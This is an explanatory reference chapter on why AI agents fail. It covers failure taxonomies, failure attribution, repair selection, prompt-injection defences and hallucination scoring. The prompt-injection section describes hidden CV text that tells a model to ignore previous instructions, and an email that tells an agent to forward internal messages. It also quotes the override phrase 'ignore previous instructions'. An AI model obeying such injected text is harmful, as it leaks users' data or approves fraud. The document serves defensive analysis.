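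Ownership and remedy differ in the model drift class too. Bajaj associates this class with the model's weights, but it includes unannounced updates by the provider and prompts that grow so long that answers get worse. A company that rents the model can shorten its prompts without changing the weights. For an unannounced update, she advises monitoring the outputs, which reveals the change but doesn't reverse it.

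### Sorting by source

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies failures by whether they came from the agent (agentic), from something outside it (non-agentic) or from both (mixed). A failure is agentic if the agent invents a value for a tool, and non-agentic if the request is valid but the outside service is down. It may be mixed if the service returns a malformed reply and the agent fails to check it. A user could see the same failed tool call in all three cases.

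The researchers extracted 397 failures from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub issues and code changes. Each failure is also labeled by type (one of 65), the stage of work at which it arose, and the ability it involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. Two people labeled samples of these records, and their agreement on the source had a kappa of 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for the papers. Their agreement on the other labels ranged from 0.61 to 0.72. In a pilot, before the team rewrote its definitions and boundary rules, it had been only about 0.3 to 0.4. These scores are well below Bajaj's 1.00, but they come from 230 records instead of 20 and are probably a better guide to how consistently people can apply such labels.

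Of the GitHub failures, 51.7% were agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. The large non-agentic share supports the MAST team's claim about base models, because training a model can't keep an outside service running, although a better model may handle the outage better. The shares also depend on what developers report, and they are more likely to file a public bug report about a broken connection than about a poor plan.

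MAST also covers only part of these failures. In Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types that match none of MAST's 14 modes, although MAST distinguishes coordination failures between agents more finely. The gap isn't surprising, since MAST was based on traces of multi-agent systems, while the GitHub records include single agents, tools and infrastructure.

Source labels are most useful here if they predict where the repair goes. The best evidence is a small inspection of 50 tool and action failures, 17 of which had a visible fix. Developers fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent. Of the seven agentic failures, they fixed four in the agent and three through configuration, the framework or documentation. The source label therefore reliably predicted the repair's location only when the cause was outside the agent. This result is promising, but with only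 17 fixes, it needs a larger study.

The tiny mixed category may understate how often both sides contribute to a failure. Annotators can use it only when both sides clearly contributed or the evidence doesn't favour either, so they assign most failures to one main source. A bug report seldom shows what would have happened if only one side had behaved differently. Repair experiments can show this, and they reveal interactions much more often.

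### Finding the step that caused a failure

All these schemes depend on somebody finding out what went wrong. Researchers call this *failure attribution* and usually define it as identifying the earliest step whose error led to the failure, and the agent that took it. In 2025 the Who&When benchmark tested it on logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

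Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on short and long traces from Who&When, which average 9 and 29 steps respectively.

| Model | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
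| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The scores on long traces are all consistent with a test set of 28 traces, where each trace is worth 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little. It is clearer that these models usually name the right agent on long traces but miss the step about two times in three. That may be enough to choose which agent's prompt to examine, but not to tell whether the agent misread a document or received the wrong one. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher.

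Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activations contain more information about failures than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of seven small open models. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the failing step in 48% of short traces, while the model's own answers identified it in 14% at best. The probe was trained on labelled failures and the model was not, which may explain some of the gap. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such activations barely distinguish the steps that cause failures from other steps until further training transforms them.

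High scores in this field often come from tests on planted errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to rank the steps of a trace by their wording. The program found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 runs in which researchers had planted an error, but in only 27% of 218 runs that failed naturally. The natural failures are harder partly because their traces have about 27 candidate steps instead of 6, and the program also had far fewer of them to learn from. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask for the tool's score on natural failures in traces as long as the company's own.

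Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the source of those 218 natural failures, three experienced annotators first worked alone. By Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two people, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They then discussed each case until they were unanimous. In *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on the step. A model marked wrong on the step may have chosen one that a competent engineer would defend. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps such disagreements, on the grounds that a failure can have several reasonable explanations.

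The *TrajAudit* annotators also tested their choices by replacing the faulty step with a corrected one, leaving everything before it unchanged, and letting the agent continue. The results suggested that the chosen steps helped cause the failures, but could not show that each was the only cause, because correcting a different step might also have worked.

### Finding the part to change

Correctly locating the step where an agent failed doesn't identify the repair. An agent may search its documents perfectly and still give an outdated answer because an earlier rule chose an old document. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *DAAF* which part of the system to change. They used a simulated telephone company's support desk and five possible edits prepared in advance: two to prompts and one each to a support procedure, a policy document and a setting for tool calls.

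In this setting, trial runs were a better basis for choosing repairs than reading the trace. An LLM that read the full trace and a description of each edit chose one that worked for 41% of the failed tasks. Random choice would have succeeded for 37%. DAAF, which had learned from 5,280 trial runs with different edits in place, chose a working edit for 81%. When the researchers applied the chosen edits, DAAF's repaired 63% of the failures and the LLM's repaired 36%, while rerunning the unchanged agent repaired 12%. The LLM's edits also broke 19% of the tasks that had previously succeeded, compared with 3% for DAAF's.

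The effects of the edits in the trial runs also depended on one another. An edit changed the outcome 11% of the time when made alone and 31% of the time when combined with others. In 472 of 1,100 pairings of a task with an edit, the edit helped at one point in a sequence of edits and hurt at another. The researchers tried only two sequences per task and ran each twice, so some of these reversals must be due to chance. But the benefit of combining edits held up on new tasks, where changing the prompt's instructions after DAAF's first repair raised the share of failures repaired from 63% to 82%.

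This resembles the shop with thirty countries' policies, which needed two changes together. A team that tests one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither part needs changing. Here both repairs could be in the scaffolding, because none of the five edits changed the model. To learn whether retraining would fix the remaining failures or make some of the edits unnecessary, the researchers would have to test a retrained model on the same tasks as a sixth option.

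## Prompt injection: retrain the model or limit what it can do

Companies have run something close to that comparison for prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. They trained models to resist it, then tested them against the same attackers with and without extra defences. Anyone who builds agents has reason to look at the results, because prompt injection tops the OWASP list despite few recorded incidents, and ATLAS includes it as a step in many attacks.

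### How a document becomes a command

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An application builds this sequence by joining its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs. It may label the documents, but the labels are also tokens, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and no step in that calculation stops a sentence in a document from working as a command.

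David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. The recruiter can't see the text, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the software and only writes something that it will later read. In a *direct* injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions.

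Prompt injection can do more harm when the model has tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden text that instructs an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attack starts when a user asks the agent to summarize the inbox. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and every agent that obeys it will leak messages.

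### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, was writing for security professionals who think prompt injection is the same problem as SQL injection, the database attack Steve Wilson also used as a comparison. Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently.

A language model has no separate route for data, so developers can't cure prompt injection by keeping data apart from instructions. They can train the model to give priority to instructions, mark documents as data, or screen them for attacks, but David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone with fewer privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused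 deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, it may be a bad place to use a language model.

He also points to the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and those that expect a cure later may repeat the mistake.

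The argument from the mechanism is sound, but it only rules out a guarantee and doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. An accounts clerk reads her manager's instructions and a fraudster's letter with the same eyes, and no training can make her impossible to deceive, yet some clerks are much harder to deceive than others. David C himself claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever solve the problem as thoroughly as programmers solved SQL injection. Only measurement can show whether a model resists attacks well enough for a particular job.

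### What training has achieved

OpenAI trains its models to ignore injections invented by an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and still finish the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

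Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks chosen from its public competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The two companies' models can't be ranked from these results, because the attacks were not identical and the tests used different safeguards. The system cards for Astra and Fable 5.1 both date from September 2026, and newer models have come out since.

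Benchmarks like this one use fixed attacks, but Gray Swan also makes Shade, an attack program that improves with practice. For the coding tests, Shade practised on earlier Claude models, using the same scenarios that Gray Swan later used to test Fable 5.1. The table shows how much the results depend on the attacker. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

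| Task given to Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Shade | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Coding | Older version of Shade | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

A buyer could correctly be told that attacks on this model succeed 0.07% or 57% of the time. Anthropic treats the highest figure as a stress test because Shade had been trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. However, an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better than one trained on older models.

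In the hardest coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's products, a classifier that looks for hacking requests can pass a request to the older model, and it did so for about 64% of requests in this test. Judging by the test's figures, attacks on Opus 4.8 worked nearly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

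This could mean that training has nearly solved the problem for coding, at least against Shade. It could also mean that the classifier diverted the most dangerous attacks, because they looked most like hacking, and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. Running the test with the classifier off would help settle which. Either way, a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent requests to a model that was easier to fool. Anthropic might block many of these attacks by diverting the requests to a more resistant model, provided it handled hacking requests as safely as the current one does. That would fix the scaffolding, although the failure looks like a weakness in the newest weights.

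Earlier results show how quickly both models and attackers improve. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use tests succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The second figure equals 11 of 14 scenarios, so if the test was the same, Fable 5.1's 2 of 14 is a large improvement. But attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed every time. Seven months later, a stronger attacker broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios on a product that used newer models.

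An attack success rate of zero therefore describes only the attacks that testers have tried. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported that attacks on it as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet". In the September tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 browser scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with them on. Cherny's claim may well have been right, but it compared Opus 5 only with earlier models.

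### Filters and marked text

Anthropic's filters inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. In the hardest coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 57% to 13% without retraining the main model. The number of scenarios that Shade could break hardly changed, because an attacker who succeeds 13% of the time and has 200 attempts will usually get through. Filters are more useful against an attacker who can try only a few times.

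Marking documents as data helps too. David C cites work at Microsoft on this, and notes that even putting a document between tags can make an injection harder. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword. Published defences generally do much worse against attackers who study them and adapt than against a fixed set of known attacks.

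He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how their products reduce it. He also recommends logging what the model reads and which tools it calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed, so a run of failed tool calls may give defenders some warning.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The remaining defences apply even after the model has obeyed the attacker. David C would rely mainly on ordinary code to limit the system's actions, because an attacker's prompts can't change how that code behaves. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

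Approval steps need the same kind of enforcement. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions created chances for mistakes, though not through injection attacks. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it, so on this measure the older model with the policy was almost as reliable as its better-trained successor without it.

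The policy is only a prompt, so it is part of the scaffolding. A payment service that refuses to move money until a person confirms is a stronger safeguard. That person needs to see the payee and amount directly from the payment service, because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, goes further by stopping untrusted text from choosing actions at all. It builds on Willison's earlier suggestion to use two models.

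1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies the amount and account number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks every tool call against a policy before allowing it.

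If the email contains a command to forward the user's contracts, nothing happens, because the model that reads the command can't call any tools and the program has no forwarding step. But the attacker can still try to change a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models doesn't protect the data passed to a correctly chosen tool, so a fraudster's account number could end up in a genuine payment. To prevent this, a policy could use the interpreter's records to refuse any account number that came from an email and accept only those on the company's list of suppliers.

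*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) rates it well above three simpler defences, including marking untrusted text, and reports a "comparatively modest utility cost". Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Whether CaMeL counts as a fix depends on how large a loss the buyer will accept. The shop with the refund chatbot would have to reject it, because the loss is 7 points and the shop would accept only 5.

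*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but part of it will probably remain. If a user says "do the jobs on the list my colleague sent", the privileged model can't plan the steps because they are in a document it isn't allowed to read. The user would have to declare the colleague trustworthy or approve each step. CaMeL also can't ensure that the quarantined model reads a document accurately, so an injected sentence could still produce a false summary.

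### Ten thousand hostile messages

To illustrate how the layers work together, suppose 10,000 hostile messages reach a company's agent, each trying to make it pay $2,000 to a fraudster. One version of the agent can send money itself, while the other can only draft payments for an employee to approve or reject. Assume a careful employee approves 2% of the fraudulent drafts and a hurried one approves 20%.

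The expected number of fraudulent payments is 10,000 × p × a, where p is the attack's success rate against the model and a is the share of fraudulent drafts that the employee approves. If the agent can send money by itself, a is 1.

| Attack success rate | Agent sends money | Careful employee approves | Hurried employee approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 payments | 20 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 20 |
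| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

Suppose the company can bear a loss of $5,000. For the agent that sends money, training that cuts attackers' success rate from 10% to 0.1% saves the owner almost $2 million but still leaves an expected loss of $20,000. Staying within the limit would require a rate of 0.025%. With a careful employee, a rate of 1% is low enough, because the expected loss is $4,000. With a hurried employee, the rate has to fall to 0.1% for the expected loss to be the same.

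The approval step isn't enough by itself either. If 10% of attacks on the model succeed, the employee has to pick out 1,000 frauds from the genuine payments, and even the careful employee lets through $40,000. Training the model better reduces the number of frauds to 10, though an employee who sees so few may become less watchful.

Training alone would be enough if each successful injection did little harm. If the worst a hostile message could do was make the agent put an email in the wrong folder, 10 misfiled emails in 10,000 wouldn't justify an approval step, because the company could move them back.

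These averages assume that the messages are all different. An attacker who finds one that works can send it 10,000 times, and if it works every time, the money-sending agent makes 10,000 payments. The careful employee would let through 200 at the same error rate, although thousands of similar requests would probably make somebody suspicious. A daily limit on payments would cap the loss however the model behaved, so a company might want one even with a very resistant model.

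### How much to restrict an agent

Payments are an unusually easy case for restrictions, because most companies already have people approve them. But companies buy agents to work unsupervised on outside material, such as customers' emails, suppliers' invoices and web documentation. Applied strictly, the rule about dropping privileges would stop a coding agent from running code or opening private files once it had read a stranger's web page, so it could do little of its job. Asking a person to approve every action uses up the time the agent was meant to save. A business that gives its agent useful powers therefore has to rely partly on the model's own resistance to injection, even if it accepts everything David C says about confusable deputies.

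Restrictions also don't help the recruiter in his example, because the model only gives an opinion on a CV and has no permissions to remove. The company could have somebody read every CV, but then it would have little need for the model. Software that removes invisible text would stop this trick, and a better-trained model might resist the same command in visible text.

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to keep agents useful without a person approving each step. It combines the filters on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. None of the 1,100 attempts in the browser tests succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, or 27 payments in the example above. The uncertainty is greater still because the ten attempts at each scenario were not independent,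 and the testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

Which layers can fix prompt injection therefore depends on the job, and no single layer is required in every job. Retraining or a filter can be enough when successful attacks are easy to undo. For an agent that can send large sums and reads messages from anyone, even the 0.07% rate measured in computer use would mean seven fraudulent payments in 10,000 messages. On present evidence, the remedy there must come from the deployment architecture, although a much more resistant model could change that. For the recruiter, the remedy has to come from the weights, the scaffolding or both. Managers can also follow David C's advice and decline to use a language model where the remaining risk is too high, though giving up the system doesn't count as a fix.

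## False statements: one label for several problems

Permission limits do little about a wrong answer that somebody believes. The usual label for such answers, "hallucination", covers failures that need quite different remedies. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj gives three examples that a user might describe simply as wrong output from the model: court cases that don't exist, an outdated regulation, and answers that changed because the provider altered the model.

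### Four wrong answers and what would have stopped them

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Searching for them in a legal database would have stopped the filing. The remedy was a professional duty lawyers already had, to check what they submit to a court, but nobody carried it out. A legal research product could also run the search automatically. This search would expose invented cases, but not real cases cited for something the court never decided.

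A better model would have invented fewer cases, but Bajaj points out that even a 0.1% error rate means one legal error in every 1,000 requests. For legal filings, she proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests, with critical failures counted three times. If each invented citation is critical, a model with a 0.1% error rate would have three times the allowed failures.

Bajaj's second example is a type of failure in which an application looks up regulations in a search index that nobody has updated, and the model accurately repeats a rule that is no longer in force. Training the model to follow its documents more closely would not help, because it already follows them. The application's developers need to rebuild the index whenever a source changes, or have the software reject documents past a certain age. Bajaj notes that such errors often go unnoticed for weeks.

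Her third example dates from March 2023, when developers who used GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface reported that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style. OpenAI had announced no update, and posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week later. The same kind of change can turn right answers into wrong ones, although these developers weren't reporting false statements. The customers needed the old model more than a retrained one. If a provider keeps dated versions available and gives notice before withdrawing them, a customer can specify a version and test the next one before switching.

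Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj blames the lack of a check on the chatbot's claims against the current policy. That check would have worked whatever produced the answer, which is useful because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation was in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the answer may have come from a badly written script, not a language model.

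The table applies this reference's definitions to the four cases, assuming that the deployer will tolerate very few errors.

| False statement | Weights | Scaffolding | Deployment architecture | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in a court filing | Fewer errors, but probably not few enough | Can fix, by searching a legal database | Can fix, by blocking the filing until somebody checks it | Can fix, if lawyers do the checking |
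| Outdated rule from a search index | Little effect | Can fix | Little effect | Helps, if somebody has the job of updating the index |
| Answers altered by an unannounced update | Can fix only if the provider restores the old behaviour | Can fix, if the old version is still available | Little effect | Needed if the provider doesn't keep old versions |
| False fare policy from a chatbot | Fewer errors, if the chatbot uses a model | Can fix, by checking the policy | Can fix only by making the chatbot nearly useless | Can fix, by changing the policy to match the answer |

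The Air Canada ruling gives companies a reason to pay for the check, because a customer may be able to recover money lost through a false answer. The ruling did not change the chatbot.

### Why models guess

The invented cases in *Mata* are what most people mean by hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such errors have ordinary statistical causes. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

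The argument has two parts, matching the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it assigns each statement a probability, and we can count the likely ones as true. Suppose the judge sees an equal mix of true statements and random errors. The proof then shows, roughly, that

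rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements.

The exact result subtracts two corrections. Both are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. False statements still aren't inevitable, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate human text poorly.

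The birthday result comes from an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to that work, explains that the framework's only standard of truth is the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. By that standard, a regulation copied from an outdated source would not be a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting researchers decide which statements count as errors.

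The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

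On this account, part of the remedy is institutional. The researchers want the main benchmarks to be scored differently. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much, because developers would still care more about the main benchmarks.

### A penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

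p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but by its own formula that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

| Confidence | Expected score, ordinary scoring | Expected score, t = 0.75 | Better choice at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
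| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses wins by 70 points to 60. If each of its 30 wrong answers loses 3 points, its score falls to −20, while the other model still has 60.

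Similar penalties have a long history in human exams, including older versions of the SAT, the US college admissions test. The researchers want benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions so that one model can do well at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the stated number. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but say this harm varies too much between uses to build into a general test.

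Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove the need for better scoring, since ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. But the penalty would do little about the outdated regulation. A model that has just read the rule in an official document has good reason to be confident, so it would answer at almost any threshold.

### Benchmarks that have changed their scoring

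Two months after the OpenAI paper, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without letting the model search for answers. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining to answer. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold set to 0.5, though they also want the threshold stated in the question.

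The benchmark also produces a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not what share of its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis now uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a ranking of models that combines several tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the January 2026 version replaced three tests and marked down some accurate models for guessing. In the November version, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses.

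Guessing often lowers a model's expected score, even though accuracy has twice the weight. Suppose a model answers 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly and 600 wrongly, and declines the other 600. On a 100-point index, answering one more question correctly would gain about 0.00125 points, while answering it wrongly would lose about 0.00417. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 77%. If it had given only 60 wrong answers, the threshold would be about 57%. Because the threshold depends on a model's other answers, Artificial Analysis couldn't follow Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to state one number in the instructions.

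The other 85% of the index mostly rewards completed work or right answers. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of one of the ten benchmarks in the OpenAI paper, makes up 10% of the index and still gives no credit for "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis has also changed its version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents read case documents and write memos and other legal work. Work now scores zero if it contains any material hallucination. The rule is sensible after *Mata*, but it doesn't reward honesty about gaps. An agent has to satisfy every criterion to pass, so one that admits in its memo that it found no precedent could also score zero.

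### What the differences between models show

The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in a test published a few weeks earlier. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that about 24% of all its responses are wrong, and a rate of 4% means that 1.6% are. Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions between September and November, so the two models may not have been tested on the same ones, but new questions are unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

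A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In September the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. Astra, by contrast, answered more questions correctly in the November test than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, found that three models declined about half or more of its questions, and warns that too much caution can severely limit a model's usefulness.

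The same study shows that knowledge and willingness to guess can vary separately. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and was wrong on almost 59%. A developer could therefore train a model to guess less without first teaching it more facts.

Large companies seem to have done this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate at the highest effort setting fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points below its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Since AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools or documents, most of the improvement probably came from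 changes to the weights.

These results count against the strongest form of Kalai and colleagues' argument, which was that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing the scoring of the dominant benchmarks. Developers have greatly reduced guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. However, the Intelligence Index had begun to penalise wrong guesses by January 2026, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether developers were responding to that. A developer could test the proposed mechanism by training two copies of one model, one with ordinary scoring and one with a penalty for wrong guesses, then comparing how often each guesses on new questions.

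Developers' own figures can be hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis had measured 51% for the same model. Both companies used the term "hallucination rate", but a gap that wide suggests they were measuring different things. A buyer needs to know what the rate is a percentage of and how hard the questions were.

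Changes to the scaffolding can also reduce guessing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older models on a small set of 50 items. With only an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have declined, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so 6% of the time. The study's composite abstention system cut GPT-3.5-turbo's rate to 4%. With that system, the three models gave either a right answer or a justified refusal on 96% to 98% of the items, so they had not simply refused everything.

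Both the weights and the scaffolding can therefore fix guessing for tasks where some errors are acceptable. Errors are not acceptable in court filings, and even a 4% rate in the example above leaves 16 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Ordinary legal questions may be easier than those in the benchmark, but a lawyer would still be wise to look up every case.

### Beyer's six kinds of hallucination

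Chance Beyer's *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, the forum post from April 2026, divides hallucination into six of its 22 patterns. According to Beyer's longer version, errors with the cause tag "training artifact" call for a change to training data or further training, and those tagged "architectural" call for a change to the network's design. The table adds changes that might stop each pattern and classifies each change by layer, using this reference's definitions.

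| Pattern | What happens | Beyer's tag | Changes that might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Drift | Details become less accurate as an answer gets longer | Training artifact | Look up each citation (scaffolding) |
| Confidence Calibration | The model sounds equally sure whether it knows or guesses | Architectural | Reward honest uncertainty (weights) |
| Completeness Illusion | The model presents a partial analysis as complete | Training artifact | Compare the answer with a checklist (scaffolding) |
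| Interpolation Error | The model fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention | Architectural | Train it to abstain (weights); supply sources (scaffolding) |
| Retrieval Contamination | The model applies something from its training where it doesn't belong | Training artifact | Retrain it (weights); supply the right document (scaffolding) |
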